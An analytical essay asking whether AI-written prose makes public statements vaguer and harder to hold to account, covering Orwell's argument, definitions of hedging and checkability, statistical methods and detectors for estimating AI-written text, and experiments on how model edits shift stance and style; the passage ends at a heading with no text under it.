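# Does AI-written text make public discourse vaguer and harder to hold to account?

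## What would it mean for public prose to become evasive?

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a system trained on large amounts of text to write or edit prose on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first such system to reach a mass audience, in November 2022. Since then, journalists, members of parliament, press officers and scientists have used models for writing that appears under their own names. Some of that writing is model-written, meaning a model generated or substantially rewrote it. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a person contributed, in which case "model-assisted" is the safer term.

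Critics complain that models push public writing toward institutional prose, which is formal, impersonal, full of abstract nouns, and careful to commit its author to little. This complaint is as much about politics as style, because accountability depends on people being able to establish what someone said or promised, check it against events, and impose consequences. Writing that commits nobody to anything would make all of that harder.

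### The worry and the opposite hope

In *Words Without Consequence*, MIT professor Deb Roy (2026) gives the broadest version of the worry, warning that people are learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". In a passage of the essay quoted by MIT News, Roy reasons that disgrace, legal penalties and loss of reputation restrain speakers because they persist and can be worse off later for what they say now, while a model has no future in which it could suffer these consequences.

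The editor Eve Fairbanks calls typical AI-written prose "writing that can't really be argued with", because there is no train of thought behind it. *The LLM Style* (2026), a post on Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes Fairbanks's essay at length. The blogger shares the frustration but doubts that AI-written prose looks strange to people who don't work with text for a living. If the blogger is right, most readers will not notice anything to object to.

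Other critics object to different faults. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat told the House of Commons that the Labour benches were offering "ChatGPT generated press releases". His evidence was the phrase "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism. The phrase is a cliché but hardly evasive, since a member can use it and still make an exact promise. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, the linguist Emily Bender regrets a drift toward the "LinkedIn average", the bland corporate style of that site. *The ChatGPT Tone or the New Authoritarianism of Digital Life* (Rojas-Andrade, 2025) treats the blandness as an ethical and political problem. Stock phrases, blandness, missing reasoning and claims that no one owns are separate faults, so evidence of one is weak evidence of another.

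There is also a decent case that models will improve public prose. Officials wrote vague letters long before 2022, and a model will put them into plain words if asked. People who find writing difficult because of their schooling, a disability or a second language can now send a council a complaint it can act on. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* retells a story from The Atlantic about a driver in Johannesburg who was frantic and incoherent after a crash, then half an hour later sent the other party a long account in polished prose. It presents the story as a clue to AI use, but the story also shows a distressed person managing to put his side in writing.

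The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that AI is necessary for an office that receives over 500 emails a week, some of them complex legal queries. IPSA, which regulates British MPs' pay and business costs, expects AI to give constituents more accessible and responsive ways to reach their MPs, with real-time updates on their enquiries. Both give reasons why replies might be quicker, but neither offers evidence that they are clearer.

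The limited evidence on clarity is mixed. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found across seven datasets that models keep the core content of a text when they polish it, which supports the optimistic view. But *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared leading models' text with paraphrases of it and found that the models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns ("to action a request") and sentences whose subject is a thing rather than a person. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversation and varied considerably between models, so how hard the text is to read depends on the model and the setting.

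### Orwell's argument

The idea that vague prose serves power is much older than AI. In his 1946 essay *Politics and the English Language*, George Orwell argued that political writing had largely become "the defence of the indefensible". Supporters could justify what governments were doing only with arguments that were too brutal for most people to face and that clashed with the parties' professed aims. They therefore needed words that would name the deed without calling up a picture of it. In Orwell's examples, "pacification" meant bombing villages from the air, driving out the inhabitants and burning the huts, and "transfer of population" meant robbing millions of peasants of their farms and sending them down the road on foot. Readers who don't picture such acts are less likely to feel outrage or to question whoever ordered them.

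Orwell blamed this partly on grammatical habits, such as using the passive instead of the active wherever possible, and noun constructions instead of verbs ("by examination of" for "by examining"). Yet his own plain description of what was called "pacification" begins "Defenceless villages are bombarded from the air", which is a passive with no agent. That wording leaves out who did the bombing but is clear about what happened, whereas "pacification" conceals both.

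Orwell's essay gives two explanations for bad prose, and they apply differently to machines. The first is insincerity. A writer whose real aims differ from the declared ones uses long words to hide the difference. The second is convenience. Ready-made phrases save effort and come to mind easily when one is writing in a hurry, but they blur the meaning even for the writer. Orwell compared the result to a prefabricated hen-house, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The soul of a dead machine* applies the image to LLMs, which it describes as the end point of a long effort to take the thinking out of writing.

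Convenience fits AI-written text better than intent does. A model has no minister to protect, so if its drafts are vague, the cause must be its training or its instructions. The vagueness can still protect a minister who leaves the draft as it is. *AI could make corporate jargon everyone's problem* (Chandler, 2026) describes research on office language by Shane Littrell of Cornell University, who defines "corporate bullshit" as a semantically empty style that uses jargon in a "functionally misleading" way. This definition can cover a model's drafts because it depends on how the words affect the reader, whatever the writer intended.

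Orwell also thought the decline of language was self-reinforcing, because bad habits spread by imitation, even among people who know better, and debased language then makes poor thinking easier. He did not count how often these habits occurred, and he admitted he was guessing when he extended the claim to German, Russian and Italian, so the essay is best read as a hypothesis with well-chosen examples.

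### One promise, four ways

To test such a hypothesis one has to say what "evasive" means, and the word covers several properties that need not travel together. Suppose a council has fallen behind on its bridges and must tell residents what happens next. Its press office might publish any of these:

- "The Highways Department will repair 40 bridges by 31 March 2027."
- "There is an 80 per cent chance that the Highways Department will repair 40 bridges by 31 March 2027."
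- "Significant progress is expected on bridge repairs."
- "Repairs will be progressed."

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". A booster, such as "clearly" or "demonstrates", raises it. Specificity is how much of a text consists of names, places, dates, amounts and other precise details. Prose is impersonal when the people who act are missing from its sentences. Writers can remove them with the passive, or with nominalization, which turns a verb or adjective into a noun ("implementation" for "implement") so that the sentence no longer has to say who acts. They can also make a thing the subject instead of a person, as in "the programme will deliver repairs", which is active but names nobody. A statement is checkable, or "falsifiable" in the everyday sense, if a reader can say in advance what observation would show it to be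 false.

The flat promise to repair 40 bridges is specific, names a department, and contains no hedges. A resident can check it by counting the repaired bridges on 1 April 2027, and if the department has repaired only 31, the promise was false.

Adding the 80 per cent hedges the promise but leaves it checkable. Thirty-one bridges alone would not refute it, because events with an 80 per cent chance fail to happen one time in five. Everyone still knows what counts as success, though, and the number itself can be tested across enough promises. A council that attached 80 per cent to fifty such promises should keep about forty. If it keeps twenty, its figures were badly wrong, and there are standard ways of scoring how wrong.

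"Significant progress is expected" sounds more confident than that, but the resident has nothing to check it against, because it gives no date or quantity and doesn't name who expects the progress. The council's spokesman could call three repaired bridges significant, and if none were repaired, he could say that progress was only expected. Some word lists would count "expected" as a mild hedge, but the sentence is evasive because "significant progress" is so vague. "Repairs will be progressed" is even more evasive, because despite the firm "will", one email to a contractor would make it true.

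A researcher who measured evasion by counting words like "may" and "chance" would therefore rate the 80 per cent promise as the most evasive of the four and find no evasion in "repairs will be progressed". Specificity is a better guide to whether a statement can be checked, but an imperfect one. "The department remains committed to the 40 bridges in its March 2025 survey" contains a number and a date but promises nothing. A sentence can also be impersonal and still be checkable. "Forty bridges will be repaired by 31 March 2027" is as easy to test against events as the original, but it doesn't name the department that should answer for a failure, which makes it harder to attach consequences.

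In real text, too, an impersonal style can occur without more hedging. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies that compared model output with human writing. One of the most frequently reported findings was that models write in a more formal and impersonal style. But some studies also found that models use "would", "might" and "could" less than people do, and "can" more. "Would", "might" and "could" are among the most common hedges in English, so on this evidence model prose is more impersonal and, by that crude measure, less hedged. The survey cannot settle how current models write, since 25 of the studies used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Its coverage is also limited, as 40 of the studies looked at English and only nine tried more than one prompt. Still, it is enough to show that an impersonal tone is not a reliable sign of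 hedging.

Hedging is not a fault in itself either. If the council's engineers put the chance at 80 per cent, a press officer who drops the figure misleads the public. The problem is an ungrounded qualification, a limit or doubt that the writer adds without support from the source material. If a model is given the flat promise and adds "subject to prevailing conditions", it gives the council an excuse that the engineers did not ask for.

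### The chain from style to accountability

With these terms in hand, the worry becomes a chain of five claims:

1. Models write, or help to write, much public text.
2. Their prose differs from what people would have written.
3. Published text has shifted accordingly.
4. Statements in that text have become less checkable.
5. Accountability suffers as a result.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If each claim had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all five being true would be only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). The evidence is also stronger for some of the claims than for others.

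Model use is the easiest part to document, though not to measure exactly. In Sweden, Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* puts the AI-assisted share of motions at 6.5 per cent for 2025–2026, up from 0.1 per cent three years before. How much that matters depends on which sentences the models wrote, since a model does little harm if it drafts the courtesies but doesn't change the commitments.

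There is also fairly secure evidence that model prose differs from human prose. When researchers asked models to make only minimal edits to essays, the revisions still changed the meaning substantially and in a common direction, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). There are plausible reasons to expect that direction to be institutional. Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, point out that models learn from people at their "most stylized, veiled", and hardly at all from ordinary talk. Ian McCarthy of Simon Fraser University makes a similar point to Chandler about the jargon-heavy company documents in the training data, and adds that the output may end up in later training data. But a move toward neutrality, for example, is a change of stance (whether a text is for, against or neutral on its question), and a neutral text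 can be full of checkable facts.

It is hard to tell how much AI has changed published text. Sourati and colleagues link the spread of language models to a decline in linguistic diversity. Tom Juzek, a computational linguist at Florida State University, accepts that corporate and academic-sounding words common in ChatGPT's output are appearing more often in print, but says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show". Institutional prose was common before language models existed, and some of the change might have happened without them. More uniform prose is also not necessarily vaguer, since writers could all converge on a style that gave dates and amounts.

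The argument is most open to challenge when it moves from style to checkability. A model can replace every verb in the council's press release but keep "40 bridges" and "31 March 2027", which makes the release less enjoyable to read without removing any information. It can also replace those details with "significant progress". Researchers cannot tell these outcomes apart by counting the words that models favour. They have to examine what the statements commit their authors to, ideally by comparing them with the source material.

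Even a real loss of checkability might not reduce accountability, which depends on institutions as well as wording. An opposition councillor can respond to "repairs will be progressed" by asking how many, and by when. Roy's missing speaker is less of a problem here than in a private chat with a machine, because a press release has a publisher. Government Communications, the British government's communications profession, says it will not use generative AI to deliver public communications, such as press releases, without human oversight. The official who approves the text has a career and a reputation to lose. Roy's concern would apply if officials started to disown what they publish, blaming the chatbot for a promise they never read. They could do this even with a specific promise, which would damage accountability without the vagueness that the chain describes.

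## How do researchers tell that a text was written with a model?

Researchers estimate how much public text models write almost entirely by inference, because authors seldom disclose using them. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, searched thousands of British and Swedish texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", and found no disclosures of model use.

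Most readers can't tell whether a model wrote a text just by reading it. In several studies that Suvanto and colleagues summarize, people were right 50 to 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people rate news fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and machine and human text got practically the same average rating. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because about 98 per cent of the fragments came from models, which left very few human ones. None of the models was newer than GPT-4o.

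People who read a lot of one genre seem to do better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that a model had written each of up to 100 essays. In a random pair of one AI-written and one human-written essay, the AI-written one would get the higher rating about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to label the essays, so this figure measures how far the officers agreed with the software. Such readers can form a reasonable suspicion about a text, but they can't count AI-written texts by the thousand.

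### Fitting a mixture

It is possible to estimate how much of a collection models wrote without judging any single text in it. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess papers submitted to a conference:

1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had a model review papers under the same instructions.
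2. For every adjective, they worked out what share of the human sentences contained it, and what share of the model's. Multiplying the probabilities of each adjective being present or absent gave the probability of any sentence x in human writing, P(x), and in the model's writing, Q(x).
3. They treated the newer reviews as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, in which α is the model-written share.
4. They chose the α that makes the newer reviews most probable, which is the α that maximizes the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences.

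Suppose the adjective "commendable" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 11 per cent of the model's. If it appears in 3 per cent of the new sentences, and α is the share of those sentences that the model wrote, then 3 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 11, and α is 20 per cent. The full method does the same for all adjectives at once.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on collections they had mixed themselves, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. On real reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the estimated share rose from 1.6 per cent before ChatGPT, when it should have been about zero, to 10.6 per cent afterwards.

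The model-written sample is the weak point, because researchers have to guess which models people used and what they asked for. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two studies of this type that put the share at 35 per cent and 18 per cent for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

### Counting surplus words

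Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoid that guess by doing without a model-written sample. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number that earlier years would have led one to expect. For each word, they took the share f of abstracts containing it at least once, and extended the trend from 2021 and 2022:

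expected share in 2024 = f(2022) + 2 × max[f(2022) − f(2021), 0]

A word that rose from 10 to 11 per cent should therefore reach 13 per cent by 2024, while a falling word is held at its 2022 level to keep the estimate cautious. The gap δ is the observed share minus the expected share. For "potential", δ was 5.2 percentage points, which suggests that at least 5.2 per cent of the abstracts had been processed with a model. The ratio of observed to expected use is more striking for rare words, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Counting abstracts that contained any one of a group of marker words raised the minimum to 13.5 per cent for 2024.

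The true share is higher, as Holzwarth and colleagues show with the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50 per cent of the biomedical abstracts they studied, against an expected 33 per cent, a gap of 17 points. But a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and a model that edits one of those adds nothing to the gap. Even if models had edited every abstract and put "these" in all of them, the gap would have been only 67 points. The model-assisted share is therefore at least 17/67, or 25 per cent. This calculation uses the same mixture equation as before, but sets the word's unknown frequency in model text to its maximum of 100 per cent instead of estimating it from a sample. Holzwarth and colleagues bring the minimum close to the true share by choosing sets of words that nearly all model-edited texts contain. In simulations, their estimate came within two points of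 the true share.

New topics probably can't explain the surplus. During the pandemic, the surplus words were almost all about content, such as "remdesivir", whereas in 2024 they were almost all style words, most of them verbs. But Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their counts cannot distinguish scientists who used a model from scientists who picked up its vocabulary. The counts also miss authors who take out "delves" before submitting, and the projection becomes less reliable with each year after 2022.

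### Labelling single documents

To say anything about one particular speech or press release, researchers need a classifier. The one that Suvanto and colleagues used is simple enough to inspect. They took 1,400 human-written texts per country from before ChatGPT and had models summarize them and write new texts from the summaries. Every common word and word pair then received a weight, and the classifier adds them up:

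s = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here each f records a word or pair of words in the text, w is its weight, and b is a constant. If s is zero or more, the label is "model-written". A word's weight starts as its count in model texts minus its count in human texts, divided by the sum of the two, so a word with 30 uses in model texts and 10 in human ones starts at +0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Anyone who disputes a label can see which words produced it, though there are usually a great many.

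Neural detectors also learn from labelled examples, but nobody can tell by inspecting them why they classified a text as they did. Pangram, a commercial detector often used in this research, labels a document as human-written, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated. The version its developer has released openly is a small language model retrained for this task.

Classifiers make more mistakes on short texts. When Suvanto and colleagues classified British ministers' statements whole, they wrongly flagged about 0.1 per cent of those from 2021. When they flagged any statement with at least one suspicious paragraph, the figure rose to over 2 per cent, because each additional paragraph was another chance for a mistake. The 6.5 per cent for Swedish motions mentioned earlier comes from the safer method of classifying whole texts.

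### What false positives do to an estimate

The difference between a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and one of 2 per cent matters a great deal when few texts are model-written. If models wrote 100 of 10,000 documents, a detector that catches all 100 but has a false positive rate of 2 per cent will also flag 198 of the 9,900 human documents. The researcher would then report that models wrote about 3 per cent of the documents, three times the true share, and humans would have written about two-thirds of the flagged documents.

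| True share | False positive rate | Share flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% | 11.8% | 15% |

Trends suffer as well. If true use rose tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent, the worse detector would show it rising only fourfold.

Real detectors also miss some model-written text, which pulls the estimate down. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

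true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

A detector that catches 70 per cent of model-written texts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones would flag 8.8 per cent of a collection in which 10 per cent of the texts are model-written. Researchers can calculate the true share from the flagged share with a formula that corrects for those two rates.

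A detector's error rate is hard to know for the particular texts being studied. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the open Pangram model to flag 1 per cent of human text in standard test collections. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. The team therefore measured the false-positive rate on the old pages and used it to correct the later figures. Any study of news or speeches can do the same with its own pre-2022 texts, and one that reports only a vendor's error rate deserves less trust.

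### How good is Pangram?

The commercial version of Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages, and it flagged two. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports one false flag among 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero misclassified any of 200 human texts, although that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent.

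This is a big improvement on the first detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on recent applications and found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

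The share of AI-written texts that Pangram misses varies widely between tests. In *Synthetic Sources?* it caught all 200 texts that three recent models had written from a few opening words. Nakajima and Mizuno gave it a harder and more realistic test, in which models reduced human abstracts to bullet points and then wrote new abstracts from them. Pangram labelled 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's versions fully human, and 79.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026. A "human" verdict from Pangram can therefore be weak evidence that no model was involved, although a flag is still strong evidence that one was.

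### When the models change

Muse-Glimmer was part of a larger experiment on how well detectors work as new models replace old ones. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts. They trained their own detectors on the results and set each one to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were looking for caught nearly everything. Those trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85 per cent of the rewrites by most new versions, but only 26.6 per cent of GPT-5's and 3.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's. They had caught over 99 per cent of the rewrites by Meta's previous model. Vocabulary had changed most in GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

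Keeping old detectors and adding new ones doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers ran all 23 detectors and counted an abstract as AI-written if any of them flagged it, they wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mix of all 23 versions kept false flags below 1 per cent, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Mixture estimates face the same risk, since a simple word-frequency detector collapsed at the same points. If estimated AI use levels off, people may have stopped adopting AI, or they may have moved to a model whose writing patterns the researchers had not sampled. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, found such a plateau in complaints and press releases during 2024 and say they cannot tell which explanation is correct.

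### Who decided what the text says

These methods all measure wording, so they can't show who decided the content. When Liang and colleagues tested their method on peer reviews, using a model to correct spelling and grammar barely changed their estimate. When a model expanded a human reviewer's outline into full prose, the result counted almost entirely as model writing, even though every point came from the human. The methods would probably count a press release that a model wrote from a press officer's note saying "40 bridges, 31 March 2027", but would probably miss one where the officer asked the model what the council should promise and then put the answer in their own words.

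The labels for single documents are just as ambiguous. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that a model has rewritten. Its "mixed" category covers any document with both human and AI text, whether a person drafted it and a model polished parts, or a model drafted it and a person added a few paragraphs.

Researchers also cannot rely on a detector to pick out the model's sentences. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes an article that openly printed passages by ChatGPT among human exchanges and references. Pangram rated the whole article 93 per cent human and labelled some of ChatGPT's passages as human with high confidence. In other trials, unchanged sentences switched category when the text around them changed. These few cases don't establish an error rate, but they are a reason not to use a detector to decide whether a person or a model wrote the one sentence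 that contains a promise.

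## What does a model do to a text it writes or edits?

In an experiment, researchers can tell which words came from the model by comparing a human draft with the model's version of it, or by recording everything a writer and a chatbot send each other. Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues did both in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, which appeared in March 2026.

### Essays about money

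Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, however they chose. They classed 28 of those 55 as light users, who said the model had produced less than 40 per cent of their text, and the other 27 as heavy users. Many of the light users used the model only to look things up or get comments on a draft.

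A larger model, GPT-4o, labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The neutral share was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. For example, if 30 per cent of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' essays would be. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large (p = 0.017), but with only 27 heavy users, the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

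It is less certain that the model caused the neutrality. Participants were randomly assigned access, but they decided how much to use it. People with no firm view about money may have been the most willing to let a model write for them, and they would have written neutral essays anyway. The randomized comparison is between all 55 people with access and all 45 without. If heavy use caused the neutrality, and light users wrote much as the controls did, the neutral share among all 55 should be about a third higher than among the controls (68.9 × 27/55 ≈ 34 per cent). If heavy use had no effect and undecided people simply chose it more often, the light users would be less neutral than the controls and the overall difference would be close to zero. The headline figure leaves out the light users, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

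The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought about money and happiness before they wrote; the opening questionnaire covered attitudes to AI and writing habits. Heavy users rated their essays as much less "in my voice" than the controls rated theirs, which may mean the essays misstated their views, or only that the style felt foreign. But they were just as satisfied with the result, and people who are satisfied with a draft have little reason to correct it.

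GPT-4o's labelling of the essays is another weak point. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of models used to label text, describes a recurring "neutrality bias", in which the model assigns too many neutral labels and too few strong ones. If GPT-4o did this equally to all the essays, the bias alone would not favour one group. But it may have wrongly labelled impersonal prose as neutral, and the heavy users' essays were impersonal, with half as many pronouns as the controls' essays and a third more adjectives. Their essays also used statistics and expert opinion as arguments more often, which, if real, give readers something to check.

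In one of the published transcripts, the model gave a more balanced answer than the question invited. A participant asked how money leads to happiness, assuming that it does, and the reply began, "The relationship between money and happiness is complex and multifaceted." The participant, who used the model only lightly, took some arguments from the answer but still wrote an essay arguing that money leads to happiness.

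### Edits of finished drafts

The second experiment avoids self-selection, because the researchers decided what the models would edit. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. Each student then received an expert's comments and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

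Even with detailed human feedback, models asked for a general revision cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent. Students working from the same feedback typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 per cent. The models also replaced far more of the original vocabulary than the students did.

The researchers also used embeddings to see whether the content had changed. An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes for a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings a little, in various directions. All three models shifted them further and in the same direction, to a region where no student's essay had been.

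The claim that this happens even with "minimal edits" needs qualifying, because the prompt behind that label asked for more than light editing. It told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". When a separate prompt asked for a revision "for grammar", without the expert's comments, the essays stayed close to the originals. Gemini's grammar edits moved them by 0.039 on the researchers' scale and GPT-5-mini's by 0.051, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" rewrites. Adding the comments roughly tripled the shift from grammar edits on a second scale, but the comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models may only have been acting on them.

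The edits made some essays more neutral and others firmer. One student granted that both sides had valid points before supporting self-driving cars. GPT-5-mini dropped that concession and called further deployment "the responsible course", a firmer position than the original. Gemini, asked to expand a paragraph about Google's research, added the nearly empty claim that the cars present "a complex dual potential". A third student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation. It also changed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the conclusion no longer followed. These are chosen examples and can't show how often each kind of change occurs, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that the overall drift was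 toward support for the cars.

Sourati and colleagues also used embeddings to conclude that models keep a text's core content, since 87 per cent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the originals. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a score for a whole text mostly reflects its subject and general meaning. An essay about self-driving cars that loses one "perhaps", or has one comparison reversed, will still score as nearly identical. In a public statement, a change that small can alter what the author has promised. Embeddings can therefore show that models edit in a common direction, but they are a poor test of whether the edits preserved a commitment.

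Editing can also remove the details that let readers check a text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models often deleted references when asked to improve scientific writing, and that dates were more typical of the human versions.

By some standards the models' versions are better. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several openly available models improve argumentative texts, including the self-driving essays. The models shortened the longer texts by 5 to 37 per cent on average, mostly by merging and rephrasing sentences, and used longer words. Ratings for persuasiveness and coherence went up, but models gave those ratings and may favour the same habits that produced the edits.

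### More nouns, fewer passives

Studies of grammar can show more precisely how models leave people out of a text. For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of about 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcasts and television scripts to news and academic articles. They gave the first passage to six models, asked each for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the human author's second passage on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

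The post-trained models used nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. In one example, a Llama model wrote of schemes that reduce "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution", without naming who causes them. The same models used present participial clauses (", promoting sustainable growth") at 2 to 5 times the human rate. These clauses make prose denser but don't necessarily obscure who is acting. When GPT-4o writes that a wrestler "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows", it is clear who is evading whom.

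GPT-4o used the passive without an agent, as in "repairs will be progressed", only about half as often as people did. Orwell condemned passives and noun constructions as parts of one evasive style, but only the passives are less common in GPT-4o's prose. Anyone who looks for evasion by counting passives will therefore conclude that the model is more direct than human writers, and will overlook its noun constructions.

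Newer models still use more nouns than human writers do. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with human writers in several genres, and found more nominalizations and participial clauses in the models' text in every case except Qwen's fiction. The evidence on adjectives is mixed. The same paper found more adjectives in nearly all the models' text, as did Abdulhai and colleagues, but the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc, which relies heavily on data from GPT-3.5, reports fewer.

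### Less variety, and less of the narrator

Models also narrow the range of styles. Sourati and colleagues (Nature Human Behaviour, August 2026) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT. Within each collection, the variance in the texts' complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent. Variance is based on squared differences, so a typical text ended up 11 to 29 per cent closer to the average. But when Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, their variance rose. All three models are now old.

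Rewriting also removed some clues to who was writing. Sourati and colleagues trained software to identify the speaker's party in 710 political speeches from Congress. On a scale where guessing would score 0.49, it scored 0.66 on the original speeches and 0.59 on the rewritten ones. It mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse. The software was reacting to wording, so its lower score on the rewritten speeches may not reflect any change in policy.

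Much newer models change ordinary people's stories in similar ways. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person accounts, including oral histories and Reddit posts. All three models shifted all 13 style measures in the same direction. When simply asked to improve the story, they cut contractions by 31 per cent and first-person pronouns by 9 per cent, and used longer words. The drop in pronouns is far smaller than in the self-driving essays, but van Nuenen counted only first-person pronouns, which are hard to avoid in a story about oneself.

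The changes most relevant to public argument were in how narrators explained themselves. Abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" became more common, and words like "because" and "therefore" became less common. The narrators also described fewer actions and looked back more. In one of the oral histories, a health insurer's chief actuary explains that "we have to make projections" of next year's costs. In Gemini's version, the role "requires accurately forecasting healthcare costs". Gemini made the sentence more impersonal by removing "we", although the narrator is still the obvious person to do the forecasting. It also made the sentence more confident by adding "accurately", which nothing in the original supports.

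In some genres, polishing made the prose more dramatic rather than more institutional. When van Nuenen asked Claude to preserve the author's voice, Claude turned a plain account of messaging a stranger into something closer to a short story, with lines such as "Something inside me shifted." The rewrites were more polished than the originals and more like each other.

### Does prediction explain it?

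Models learn to write by predicting the next word of existing text, and Sourati and colleagues suggest that this favours common phrasing over rare. That explanation is incomplete, because learning to predict words does not by itself reduce variety. If people choose one phrase 60 per cent of the time and its rival 40 per cent, a model that learned those proportions perfectly and chose at random in the same proportions would be as varied as people are.

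The extra step might be the way that software draws the words. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities first:

adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the 60:40 split unchanged. At T = 0.7 it becomes about 64:36, and as T approaches zero, the more common phrase's share approaches 100%. Lower temperatures therefore make text more typical, but when van Nuenen repeated the rewriting at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, the pattern of changes was almost the same each time. So the model's probabilities must already have been tilted toward certain wording.

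Reinhart and colleagues offer the best evidence on where models' noun-heavy style comes from. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 models: a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a version that has also been post-trained to answer questions and follow instructions. The base versions used most grammatical features at close to human rates, and the post-trained ones did not. Since the post-trained versions were built from the base versions, post-training must have introduced much of the noun-heavy style. Making the model larger did not remove it.

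This comparison covers one family of models from 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it on GPT-4o, because the company has not released a base version of that model. Similar averages also don't mean that base models write well; one used the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text.

### What raters reward

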